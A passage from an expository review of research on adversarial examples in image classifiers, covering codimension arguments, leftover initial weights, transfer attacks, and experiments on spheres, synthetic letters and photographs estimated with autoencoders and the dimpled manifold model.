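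For fixed n, this fraction falls to zero as the codimension grows. With d = 3072, k = 20 and one example for every patch of manifold with sides of length ε, it is about 10⁻²⁷. The fraction is so small because nearly all of a high-dimensional tube's volume is close to its outer surface. A point there is almost ε away from the manifold, so it falls inside a ball only if a training example is very close to the nearest point on the manifold. The number of examples needed to cover the whole tube grows at least as fast as (d−k)^(k/2), whereas the number needed to cover the manifold doesn't depend on d.

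A classifier can still behave predictably outside the balls. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, and if the examples are dense, the region belonging to each one extends far off the manifold. For two parallel flat surfaces, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a learner that is reliable only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is 1,024 times as many for k = 20.

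Their experiments are consistent with their proofs. They placed two classes on concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, then added dimensions in which the data did not vary. Ordinary networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension rose, while a nearest-neighbour classifier correctly classified essentially all of the same perturbed points. On two parallel planes, an adversarially trained network with 6,498 training examples was less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450.

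High codimension therefore provides many directions in which a classifier could go wrong, but whether it does depends on how it classifies points away from the data. Using nearest neighbours doesn't solve the problem in general, because real image datasets don't sample the data manifold nearly densely enough. On MNIST, an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier did fool it, though the altered digits began to look like the digits it mistook them for.

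The circles are weaker evidence about the direction of perturbations. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that 88% of perturbations were within 10 degrees of the normal directions at codimension 1, and 93% at codimension 500. At codimension 500, nearly all random vectors would also be that close. At codimension 1, only 11% would be, but the normal direction also leads straight towards the other circle, so the true class changes in that direction.

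*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) searched trained networks for adversarial dimensions and found more than 50 for every CIFAR-10 test image it tried, but fewer than 30 for over 95% of the MNIST images. This fits the argument, since CIFAR-10 has the higher codimension. However, the paper says another likely reason for the difference is that most MNIST pixels are already close to fully black or white, which makes the search harder.

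### Weights that training never changes

Unlike an SVM, a neural network starts training with random weights. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove that if the data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, part of this randomness remains after training and makes the network vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

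Their network has d inputs and m hidden neurons, and its score is

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ·max(0, wᵢ·x).

Neuron i computes a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights wᵢ, and outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. The score is the sum of the neurons' outputs, each multiplied by its output weight uᵢ, and the sign of the score is the predicted class. The entries of wᵢ start as independent normal random numbers with variance 1/d. Each uᵢ is either 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed. The data lie in a flat subspace P with d − ℓ dimensions, so ℓ is the codimension.

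Gradient descent changes wᵢ by adding or subtracting multiples of the training examples that activate neuron i. Those examples all lie in P, so the changes do too. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to P therefore keeps its random starting value, however long training lasts. This part has no effect on the scores of training examples, but it does affect the scores of inputs outside P.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. At a point in P where k neurons are active (k now counts neurons, not manifold dimensions), the off-manifold part of the gradient is the sum of k leftover random vectors, each multiplied by ±1/√m. Each of its ℓ coordinates has variance k/(md), so its squared length should be about kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that it is at least half of that, so

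length of the off-manifold gradient ≥ √(kℓ / 2md),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). The bound depends only on the fraction of neurons that are active, k/m, and the fraction of directions that lead off the manifold, ℓ/d.

For CIFAR-10, they found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. If we treat those as the manifold, ℓ is 3,072 − 216 = 2,856. With half the neurons active, the bound is √(0.5 × 2856 / (2 × 3072)), or about 0.48, and the chance that it fails is negligible. If the gradient stayed constant, a score of 1 would fall to zero over an L2 distance of about 2. On the scale Melamed and colleagues use, where pixel values are around 1, the image has a length of about √3072, or 55.

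How far a real network's score has to fall to change the predicted class depends on training. Melamed and colleagues argue that training effectively stops once the examples closest to the boundary have scores of around log²(d), which is much smaller than √d when d is large enough. CIFAR-10's dimension of 3,072 isn't large enough, since log²(d) is about 64 and √d is about 55. Scores in practice are probably well below 64, so the perturbation may still be small, but this argument doesn't prove that for CIFAR-10.

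A steep gradient also doesn't guarantee that the label flips, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. A second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation that works. For an input with a positive score, it adds up the leftover parts of all the neurons with negative output weights and subtracts those of all the neurons with positive ones. Moving in this direction raises the input to the first group and lowers the input to the second. For an input with a negative score, the direction is reversed. If x₀ is the original input, the perturbation has a length of at most

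8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the current label.

The direction is the same for every input, apart from its sign. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported such universal perturbations for real image classifiers in 2017. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) traces them to gradients that point in similar directions at many inputs. Its results don't assume low-dimensional data, so a universal perturbation doesn't by itself show that leftover weights are responsible.

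A version of the random-direction baseline has also been proved for gradients. If a 20-dimensional tangent plane in CIFAR-10 were unrelated to the gradient, an attack confined to the plane would have to be about 12 times as long as an unrestricted one.

### Two remedies

If leftover random weights are the problem, we can start with smaller ones. When the starting weights have standard deviation β, the off-manifold gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m). The usual choice is β = 1/√d. Melamed and colleagues show that β = 1/(d√2) keeps the gradient below 1/√d. For CIFAR-10, this limit is 0.018, and the starting weights are about 78 times smaller than usual.

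The other remedy is L2 regularisation, which adds ½λ‖w‖² to the loss and so shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Fitting the data counteracts this shrinkage in useful directions, but not in directions perpendicular to P. After T steps with step size η, the part of the weights perpendicular to P is (1 − ηλ)^T times its starting value. Shrinking it by a factor of 78 takes about 44,000 steps if η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001.

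They tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network with two datasets. One contained random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and the other contained MNIST digits reduced to their 32 main directions. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a larger factor increased the distance that unrestricted and off-manifold attacks had to move an input to flip its label. It had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace, as the theory predicts.

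But image classifiers are already commonly trained with L2 regularisation, and they remain easy to fool. So weights left over from initialisation are probably not the main cause of adversarial examples in practice, though they may contribute where regularisation is weak or training is short.

### How far the theorems reach

The gradient bound holds for any number of neurons, but the theorem that a flipping perturbation exists also requires

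ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d).

The proof requires the neurons' leftover parts to be nearly perpendicular to one another, so that pushing one neuron doesn't disturb the rest. This takes many more spare dimensions (ℓ) than neurons. CIFAR-10 has 2,856 spare dimensions, and the proof requires at least 2,730 for eight neurons and 3,180 for nine, so the limit is eight. For MNIST, where 153 directions hold 95% of the variance, the limit is three, and both limits are too small for a useful image classifier.

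Even with eight neurons, the guarantee is weak. If two of them are active and oppose the current label, the bound on the perturbation's length is about 47 times the score. For a score of 1, that is most of the length of the image. The gradient suggests that the actual perturbation could be far shorter, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Melamed and colleagues describe the limit on neurons as a technical limitation of their proof, and their experiments with deeper networks show similar effects.

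Flatness is a more serious restriction, because on a curved manifold the normal directions at one point may be tangent directions at another. Examples from elsewhere on the manifold can then change weights that would have kept their random initial values if the data were flat. Melamed and colleagues leave open which conditions on a curved manifold, the data and the network would guarantee a small adversarial perturbation perpendicular to the tangent plane.

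Real data don't lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace. In CIFAR-10, the 2,856 directions with the least variance still hold 5% of the total, so training provides some signal there.

*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) studies what gradient descent does with a weak signal. The paper calls directions of high variance on-manifold and directions of low variance off-manifold. In its example, a classifier has to tell birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and is usually enough to distinguish them, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. For those, the classifier also has to use the presence or absence of a beak, which varies much less.

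Gradient descent learns the two features at very different speeds. Training becomes unstable if the step size is much larger than the inverse of the largest variance, and steps small enough to avoid this make slow progress on the low-variance feature. If one feature has a hundredth of the spread of the other, it has a ten-thousandth of the variance, and learning to use it takes roughly 10,000 times as many steps. In a two-dimensional illustration, the network classified every training and test point correctly after 100 passes through the data, but the decision boundary was still close to many of them and kept moving away as training continued.

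Haldar and colleagues prove convergence results of this kind for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. They also report that ordinary networks became much more robust when trained for longer or with second-order methods, which adjust the step size for each direction. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, reduced this improvement.

This is compatible with Tanay and Griffin's advice to discourage weights on low-variance directions, although it looks like the opposite, because the two concern different kinds of low-variance direction. Birds have beaks and insects don't, so the beak separates the two classes by a wide gap even though it varies little within each class. In Tanay and Griffin's case, the low-variance directions separate the classes only by fitting accidents of the training set. A classifier should shift weight from the second kind of direction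 to the first, but we can't tell them apart by low variance alone.

Haldar and colleagues also point out that if unused dimensions were the only cause, removing them should make classifiers robust, yet earlier experiments that reduced the data to its main directions didn't improve robustness.

### Splitting the risk into two parts

The adversarial risk of a classifier is the probability that a random example has a misclassified point within distance ε of it. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* defines two narrower risks. The in-manifold risk counts only misclassified points on the manifold, and the normal risk counts only those reached by moving at right angles to it. For a smooth manifold and a small enough ε, the paper proves that

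adversarial risk(ε) ≤ ordinary error + normal risk(ε) + in-manifold risk(2ε) + a nearby-normal term.

To see why, take a misclassified point x′ within ε of an example x, and let x″ be the point on the manifold closest to x′. Since x is also on the manifold, x″ is at most ε from x′ and so at most 2ε from x. If the classifier gets x″ wrong, x has an in-manifold adversarial example. If it gets x″ right, x″ is vulnerable to a normal perturbation, because moving from x″ to x′ flips the label. The last term in the bound covers examples that are near such a point but not themselves vulnerable to a normal perturbation.

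That term can account for the entire risk. In the paper's example, the manifold is a line segment of length 1 in the plane, and every point on it has the same label. The decision boundary runs at a height of 1 above the segment, except at n narrow slots where it dips to ε/2, with a mirror image below. With ε = 0.1 and 100 slots, the slots cover 1% of the segment. Moving straight up by 0.1 changes the predicted label for only 1% of points, so the normal risk is 1%. Moving along the segment never changes it, so the in-manifold risk is zero. But every point is within about 0.005 of a slot, so a slightly diagonal step can change the predicted label for every point, which makes the adversarial risk 100%.

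The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that adversarial risk can be nonzero when both other risks are zero. The example shows this only in the limit, because the normal risk approaches zero as n grows but never reaches it. If the normal risk is exactly zero, the nearby-normal term disappears from the bound, and if the in-manifold risk at 2ε is also zero, the adversarial risk must be zero. Still, an experiment that tests only perpendicular and tangential changes on a finite sample could easily miss a 1% risk and wrongly suggest that the classifier is robust.

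The bound can also be too loose to be useful. On a circle divided into quarters with alternating labels, with ε = 0.25, an ordinary network had a measured adversarial risk of 31%, while the bound was 100%. Most of that 31% isn't adversarial in the sense used by Stutz and colleagues, because this measure of risk compares the classifier's answer at the perturbed point with the label of the original point, even if the true label has changed. About 32% of the circle is within 0.25 of a point where the label changes, so a perfect classifier would have nearly the same measured risk.

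### Why perturbations transfer between models

Attackers often can't see the model they want to fool, so they build a substitute, find adversarial examples for it and try those on the target. This often works, and Papernot and colleagues found that it can work even when the substitute is inaccurate. Leftover starting weights don't explain this, because they are unrelated in two networks with independent random starts. A perturbation made from one network's leftover weights should therefore have little effect on the other.

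Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, propose that the models have learned the same shape for the data. In their theory, a classifier's score is the product of two functions. The first is positive for inputs closer to one class and negative for inputs closer to the other. The second depends only on the distance D from the manifold:

φ(x) = (r − D) / (r + D).

φ is 1 on the manifold, zero at distance r, and negative beyond that, which reverses the label. Chen and Liu assume that the classes are too far apart for a perturbation within the size limit to change the sign of the first function, so only φ can flip the label. If the substitute and the target have the same φ, every adversarial example for the substitute also fools the target, provided that the substitute had learned to assign the original input to a class. That class need not be correct, which would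 explain Papernot and colleagues' result.

The theory also gives a reason why transfer sometimes fails. If the manifold bends sharply, a step away from one part of it may lead towards another, so the input stays within r of the manifold and keeps its label. Chen and Liu prove that every point has an off-manifold adversarial example if r is smaller than a constant that measures how tightly the manifold bends. Unlike Melamed and colleagues' theorems, this result covers curved manifolds, but Chen and Liu choose the form of the classifier by hand instead of deriving it from training. For ordinary ReLU networks that approximate their classifiers, they can show only that the perturbation limits the target's confidence in its original answer, not that it changes the label.

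The choice of φ also seems inconsistent with how real classifiers respond to noise. Since φ depends only on distance, a step far enough off the manifold in any direction reverses the label. Random noise should then fool a classifier about as well as an adversarial perturbation of the same length, but Szegedy and colleagues' far noisier digits were still classified correctly about half the time. To explain transfer in real networks, the theory would need models to be vulnerable in the same particular directions, not just at the same distance. Models might share these directions because similar training data make their internal features overlap in similar ways.

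## Experiments in which the data manifold is known

Researchers can avoid estimating the data manifold by generating the data themselves. If a formula or a drawing program produces every example, they can check whether it could have produced a perturbed input, and they can usually work out the correct label. For this reason, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) analyses mixtures of Gaussian distributions, which have very simple formulas. The two best-known experiments used spheres and printed letters, and their results seem at first to conflict.

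### Errors on the surface of a sphere

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point in 500-dimensional space lies on. The spheres are centered at the origin and have radii 1 and 1.3, and the data points are spread evenly over each. A point is on the data manifold if its distance from the origin is exactly 1 or 1.3, and that distance also gives its label.

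The main network had two hidden layers and was trained on 50 million different points. It classified 10 million new points from each sphere without error, so its error rate is very unlikely to be much above 1 in 10 million.

The attack used to find errors on the manifold is PGD with a different projection step. After each step along the gradient, it rescales the point to its original distance from the origin. This puts the point back on the sphere it came from, so its true label can't change. The search stops at the first point that the network gets wrong.

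The nearest error this attack found was, on average, 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. An accurate network can therefore have an error on the manifold close to almost every data point, so not all adversarial examples are off-manifold.

Gilmer and colleagues used a simpler network to show how these errors escape random testing. Its decision boundary is the set of points where

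α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated version of the input. The network is right everywhere if every coefficient α is between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, most of the 500 coefficients were outside this range (the paper gives 325 in one place and 394 in another). The estimated error rate was still at most about 10⁻¹¹. A random point has its length spread over all 500 axes, so the mistakes in the coefficients average out. An attack moves the point towards the axes with the worst coefficients, where they don't.

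With unlimited training data, the same network learned all 500 coefficients correctly and had no adversarial examples. But a network that started from a perfect solution developed errors within 1,000 steps of further training. This can happen because training lowers the average loss, which can fall even while the worst-case loss rises.

### Why a tiny error rate puts errors nearby

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. Let μ be the fraction of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and n the number of input dimensions. The average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

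Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed variable exceeds with probability μ. The only property of the classifier that matters is its error rate.

The proof uses the known geometric result that, among all regions covering a given fraction of a sphere, a round cap is furthest from the other points on average. We can therefore assume that the errors form a cap around the north pole, and we only need to work out how far the cap extends.

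The squares of a point's n coordinates add to 1, so each square averages 1/n. In high dimensions, each coordinate is close to normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. A cap of errors covering 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10. Nearly all of the sphere's surface is close to the equator, so a typical point is about 0.10 away from an error.

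Making the classifier more accurate raises the limit only a little. It rises to 0.23 at an error rate of 1 in 10 million and to 0.41 at 10⁻²⁰, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures and found that their errors were about as far away as the theorem allows, so the networks were not unusually fragile for their error rates.

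The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers are possible here. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that separates the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack. The method links any two points closer together than a threshold slightly above 1.41, which connects the points on the inner sphere and leaves those on the outer sphere isolated.

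The theorem also requires the manifold to have many dimensions. A cap covering 1% of a sphere's surface starts at a height of 0.10 in 500 dimensions, 0.49 in 21 dimensions and 0.79 in 7 dimensions. The surface of the sphere in 21 dimensions has 20 dimensions, like the CIFAR-10 estimate. Consistent with this, Gilmer and colleagues found no errors with the attack when they trained the same kind of network on spheres in fewer than 100 dimensions.

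For MNIST, they showed that geometry alone can't explain how close the errors are. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors containing 1% of the digits, at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. For Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the estimated average distance was 5.0 and the error rate was 1.4%, so it was more robust than the ordinary network but less accurate.

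Spheres in 500 dimensions also differ from images because their codimension is only 1. *Distance Learner* (2022) placed concentric spheres in a space with many more dimensions than the spheres themselves, to resemble real data more closely, and found adversarial examples there too.

### Letters with known transformations

Stutz and colleagues built FONTS, a dataset that looks more like ordinary images. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces from Google's font collection. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter at random and draws it at 28 by 28 pixels. The dataset has 112 versions of each letter in each typeface, for a total of 1.12 million images.

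Once the letter and font are fixed, only six numbers vary: two for the shift, two for the shear, one for the scale and one for the rotation. Each letter in each font therefore has its own six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space, with a codimension of 778. The program is differentiable, so we can calculate how every pixel changes with each of the six numbers.

Stutz and colleagues made regular adversarial examples with PGD, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then projected each perturbed image back onto the manifold by searching for the six numbers that produce the closest image in L2 distance. The closest image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. Stutz and colleagues concluded that the perturbations leave the manifold almost at right angles.

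The search kept the letter and font fixed, so it would have missed any closer image in another font. The measured distances are therefore upper limits, although another font is unlikely to match what looks like random noise.

A bigger problem is that random noise would have given nearly the same result. With six tangent directions out of 784, a random perturbation has about √(6/784), or 9%, of its length along the manifold. The perturbed image's distance to the manifold is 99.6% of the perturbation's length, and projecting the image onto the manifold would also return almost exactly the original. Distance is also an insensitive measure. If 30% of a perturbation's length were along the manifold, more than three times the chance level, the perturbed image's distance to the manifold would still be 95% of that length.

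The FONTS results therefore show that regular adversarial examples leave the manifold, but not that they leave it more directly than random perturbations would. We would need to know what share of each perturbation lies along the manifold to test this, and Stutz and colleagues don't report it.

They do give a theoretical reason to expect a share below chance. If a well-trained classifier has the same loss at every point on the manifold near x, the gradient at x has no component tangent to the manifold. The weak point is the assumption of constant loss, because a real classifier's loss is at best nearly constant on the manifold, and it isn't constant where there is an on-manifold adversarial example nearby.

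### Attacking the transformations instead of the pixels

To find on-manifold adversarial examples, Stutz and colleagues attacked the six numbers directly. Their latent-space attack treats the drawing program as the generator G and the six numbers as its code z, and looks for the change ζ that maximises the classifier's loss,

L(f(G(z + ζ)), y), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3.

It uses the same kind of search as before, but the gradient now passes through the drawing program as well as the classifier. Every image it tries is a properly drawn letter in the original font.

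The attack found letters that the classifier misread after a modest shift, rotation or change of shape, though these were much harder to find than regular adversarial examples. The original letter is usually still the correct label, but FONTS allows rotations of up to 90 degrees, and an H on its side looks a lot like an I with serifs.

Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. Classifiers with more training data had lower test error, and the latent-space attack succeeded less often against them. The success rate of regular attacks barely changed, and for fully connected networks it stayed near 100% whatever the test error.

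"Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization" concludes that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that the drawing program could have produced, so misclassifying it is an ordinary test error found by a search. This seems right as a description of the errors, but a low test error doesn't always mean that on-manifold errors are far away. On the 500-dimensional spheres, a network that made no errors in 20 million tests still had an error close to almost every point. The image manifold has only six dimensions, so rare errors can be much further from a typical image.

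If on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors, training on them should improve ordinary accuracy. On-manifold adversarial training runs the latent-space attack during training and adds the resulting images, with their correct labels, to the training data. On FONTS, this reduced test error considerably, especially when there were few training images. Randomly changing the same six numbers was not effective. On-manifold training did not make the classifiers more robust to regular attacks.

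Regular adversarial training reduced accuracy, but more data could make up the loss. With a larger network, ResNet-13, adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of normal training. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the network having to learn about off-manifold noise patterns as well as letters.

Stutz and colleagues use their definition of an adversarial example to dispute a claim by Tsipras and colleagues that robustness and accuracy are inherently in conflict. In a two-feature version of their example, the label is 1 or −1. The first feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the second is normally distributed around 3 or −3, depending on the label. The adversary can move the second feature by 6, which turns a typical value for one class into a typical value for the other. Stutz and colleagues don't count the result as adversarial,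 because the other label is now far more probable. They acknowledge that this reply depends on their definition.

### Replacing the known manifold with a learned one

Stutz and colleagues repeated the experiments on EMNIST (a larger dataset similar to MNIST), Fashion-MNIST, and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces). For these datasets they had to rely on their learned generators, one for each class, each with a code of ten numbers.

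On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the learned manifolds often produced sensible adversarial examples, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. As on FONTS, classifiers with lower test error were harder to fool on the learned manifold. This relationship was clear on EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less like the classifier's real errors. On CelebA, most on-manifold examples were not very realistic.

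On-manifold adversarial training was also less effective with a learned generator. It still helped on EMNIST, but the benefit mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Stutz and colleagues also replaced the learned generator with the six transformations from FONTS, which restored the benefit.

A further test showed the importance of correct labels. When a single generator was trained on all the digits together, some of its adversarial examples turned into other digits. Training on these with the original labels slightly reduced accuracy.

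Ten numbers may also be too few. Ten fits Pope and colleagues' estimates for MNIST, but diffusion-based estimates are much higher. If those are closer to the truth, the generators leave out most of the ways digits vary, and the attack can't find errors that depend on them.

On EMNIST, Stutz and colleagues used 50 nearby images to define a flat approximation to the manifold, then measured how far regular adversarial examples were from it. The distance was again about equal to the length of the perturbation. A random perturbation would give a similar result, because its component in a 50-dimensional subspace would have 25% of its length, leaving a distance of 97% of its length. The comparison with on-manifold examples is more informative, because those were clearly closer to the approximate manifold.

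### Drawn curves and rendered objects

Neither the spheres nor FONTS includes the boundary between classes, because the spheres never touch and the FONTS attack keeps the letter fixed. To include it, Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated images of curves for the task of classifying whether each curve crosses itself. Their program recomputes the correct label after every change, so an attack doesn't count as successful if it has changed the correct label.

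They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million of these images, and it reached 98.75% accuracy. They tried latent-space attacks of nine sizes, and the most effective one only reduced accuracy to 94.8%. Larger attacks reduced accuracy less, partly because moving further along the manifold can make a curve easier to classify. A pixel attack with an L2 norm of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%.

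The on-manifold errors also tended to occur on difficult images, where a small change to the curve would have changed the correct answer. Off-manifold errors occurred on both easy and difficult images. Kindermans and Staats therefore call the on-manifold errors excusable.

They also found that a perturbation's appearance doesn't reliably show whether it is on the manifold. When they trained a network on images with added random noise, the perturbations that fooled it were concentrated on meaningful parts of the curve. But when they split these perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, most of the effect came from the off-manifold part.

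On-manifold errors were much more common in an experiment with three-dimensional objects. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered about 500,000 images of objects from 11 categories with random camera and lighting settings. They searched for small changes to the camera settings that would make a network misclassify an object it had classified correctly. For a ResNet18, they found such changes for 71% of images, with an average change of 1.83% of the available range.

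The networks that Madan and colleagues tested were not very accurate. The ResNet18 misclassified a quarter of randomly chosen test images, so it isn't surprising that errors were close to the images it got right. Madan and colleagues nevertheless treat these errors as a worrying new kind of adversarial example.

| Network | Test accuracy | Images with a camera change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
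| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% |

The more accurate networks were generally harder to fool, as Stutz and colleagues' account predicts, but seven networks with different designs are limited evidence.

### Why the spheres and the letters don't conflict

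Gilmer and colleagues constrained their attack to the manifold and showed that errors exist there. Stutz and colleagues limited only the size of PGD's perturbations and found that the perturbed inputs left the manifold. These results are compatible if errors exist both on and off the manifold and the off-manifold ones are usually closer to the original input.

How much closer off-manifold errors are than on-manifold ones depends on the data. On the spheres, 499 of the 500 directions at any point run along the manifold and the remaining one leads straight in or out, so even a random change is almost entirely on-manifold. In randomly chosen slices, the network's boundary was about halfway between the spheres, 0.15 from the inner one. That is only slightly closer than the average on-manifold error, at 0.18, and a point halfway between the spheres has no correct label.

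In FONTS, 778 of the 784 directions lead off the manifold, and moving along the manifold can change individual pixels a lot. Rotating a letter slightly can switch a pixel at its edge from black to white, while a regular attack may be limited to changing each pixel by 0.3. The same is true of learned manifolds. *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Stutz, 2022) gives an example in which no number in the latent code changed by more than 0.16, but at least one pixel changed by 0.99. A search with a small pixel limit can't reach such an image, so it will find off-manifold errors if there are any within the limit.

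This also explains why the two groups reach different conclusions about accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues say that reducing test error is the only way to make a classifier significantly more robust on the spheres, while Stutz and colleagues find that reducing it has almost no effect on the success of regular attacks. Test error measures mistakes on the manifold, where Gilmer and colleagues also search for adversarial examples. Regular attacks on FONTS exploit the classifier's behaviour off the manifold, which test error doesn't measure.

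Photographs probably resemble FONTS more than the spheres, because their estimated codimension is in the thousands. But their manifolds almost certainly have more than six dimensions, and higher-dimensional manifolds can have on-manifold errors much closer to typical images. Madan and colleagues tested the effect of dimension on two box-shaped classes, where every small change stays on the manifold. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions increased the training data needed for robustness almost 100-fold, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million examples were not enough.

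## Experiments on real images with an estimated manifold

Photographs don't come from a known formula or drawing program, so researchers have to estimate their manifold before they can tell whether a perturbation leaves it. The two most direct studies seem to disagree. Shamir and colleagues found that the nearest errors off the estimated manifold were 3.5 to 6 times closer than those on it. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) report that attacks along the manifold succeed more often than attacks off it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the two groups estimated the manifold and measured the size of a perturbation.

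### Four ways to estimate the manifold

Shamir and colleagues used an autoencoder, with a code of k numbers for each image x and a decoded version x′. They added a small amount to one code number, decoded again and recorded how the image changed. Repeating this for every code number gives k directions in pixel space, which span the estimated tangent plane. If these directions are the columns of a matrix A, the part of a perturbation d that lies in the plane is

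A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀd.

*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) uses the same formula to measure the on-manifold part of the perturbations in adversarial training. The method computes each image's matrix once, before training starts, because recomputing it in every pass through the data would be slow.

Researchers choose the code length k by hand, so k doesn't measure the manifold's dimension. The plane touches the estimated surface at x′ rather than at x. Any detail the decoder can't reproduce counts as off-manifold, even if real photographs vary in that detail.

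Nearest neighbours can provide tangent directions without a trained model. If enough images lie close to x, the differences between them and x approximate the tangent directions. Stutz and colleagues did this with 50 neighbours on EMNIST. Some detectors of adversarial examples also rely on neighbours. Drenkow (2022), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, describes one that estimates the intrinsic dimension around an input and another that looks for inconsistencies among its neighbours. Estimating tangent directions this way is harder for photographs because they have no close neighbours. A straight line between two distant photographs cuts across any bend in the manifold, so it may be far from a tangent direction. Fifty neighbours also can't reveal more than 50 tangent directions, even if the manifold has more.

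Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of images varies most, and the first q of them can be used to approximate the manifold. Xiao and colleagues did this separately for each class. The method needs no reconstruction, so an attack can start from the real image. But it gives each class a single flat space, even though the natural ways to change a side view of an aircraft differ from those for a view from below. There is also no obvious choice of q, because the variance declines gradually from one component to the next.

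A generative model can follow a curved surface, though not always accurately. Xiao and colleagues found that small changes to the code blurred the images from their CIFAR-10 generator, so they allowed only very small changes. Attacking a real photograph this way also requires finding its code, and decoding that code only approximates the photograph.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues made their measurements to test a theory about how training shapes the decision boundary. The usual picture shows images of two classes as clusters on a flat sheet, with the boundary as a line between them. Suppose that the sheet hangs horizontally at mid-height in a room. They argue that training makes the boundary a second sheet lying almost flat against the first, much like Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, rather than a wall extending up and down from the line. This second sheet passes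 slightly below the images of one class and slightly above the images of the other, which gives it shallow dimples.

Shamir and colleagues describe training in two phases. A randomly initialised network may start with a boundary well above some part of the image sheet, so all the images there are on the same side of it and those of one class are misclassified. Training pushes the boundary down towards the misclassified images and leaves it alone near the others. Where the boundary starts below the images, training pushes it up. Shamir and colleagues call this movement towards the image sheet the clinging phase. In the slower dimpling phase, training bends the boundary around individual clusters until most images are on the correct side.

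A steep gradient perpendicular to the image manifold makes the second phase easier. If the network's score changes quickly with distance from the manifold, a shallow dimple in the decision boundary is enough for a confident answer, and the boundary doesn't have to bend sharply between neighbouring images of different classes. The steep gradient also means that a short step perpendicular to the manifold changes the label.

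The model accounts for several facts about adversarial examples:

- Every photograph of a cat can have an input labelled "guacamole" next to it, because the space beyond the boundary contains vast numbers of inputs with that label that don't look like guacamole.
- The perturbations needed for different images have similar lengths, because the boundary runs roughly parallel to the image sheet.
- Adding adversarial examples to the training data doesn't close the gap between two classes, because the examples from each class move in opposite vertical directions.
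- Adversarial training is harder than ordinary training and may reduce accuracy, because the dimples have to be deeper and the boundary has to bend more sharply.

Shamir and colleagues also apply the model to networks that learn from relabelled adversarial images. In the revised paper, they add that the gradient should point partly along the manifold once the dimples are deep enough. This would explain why perturbations against adversarially trained networks partly resemble the target class.

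The proposed explanation that perturbations look noisy because they are perpendicular to the manifold is weaker than the others. An appendix to the same paper gives a simpler reason. An L-infinity attack changes an unimportant background pixel as much as an important one, which produces even static over the whole picture. L2 attacks don't do this, and their perturbations follow the outline of the object like a halo.

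To observe the two phases, Shamir and colleagues trained a two-layer network on points from a line in a square and from a flat sheet in a cube. The decision boundary moved close to the data within the first few training passes and formed dimples later. On CIFAR-10, they merged the ten classes into two and tracked the average distance from 100 images to the boundary, which fell during the first passes and then stayed roughly constant.

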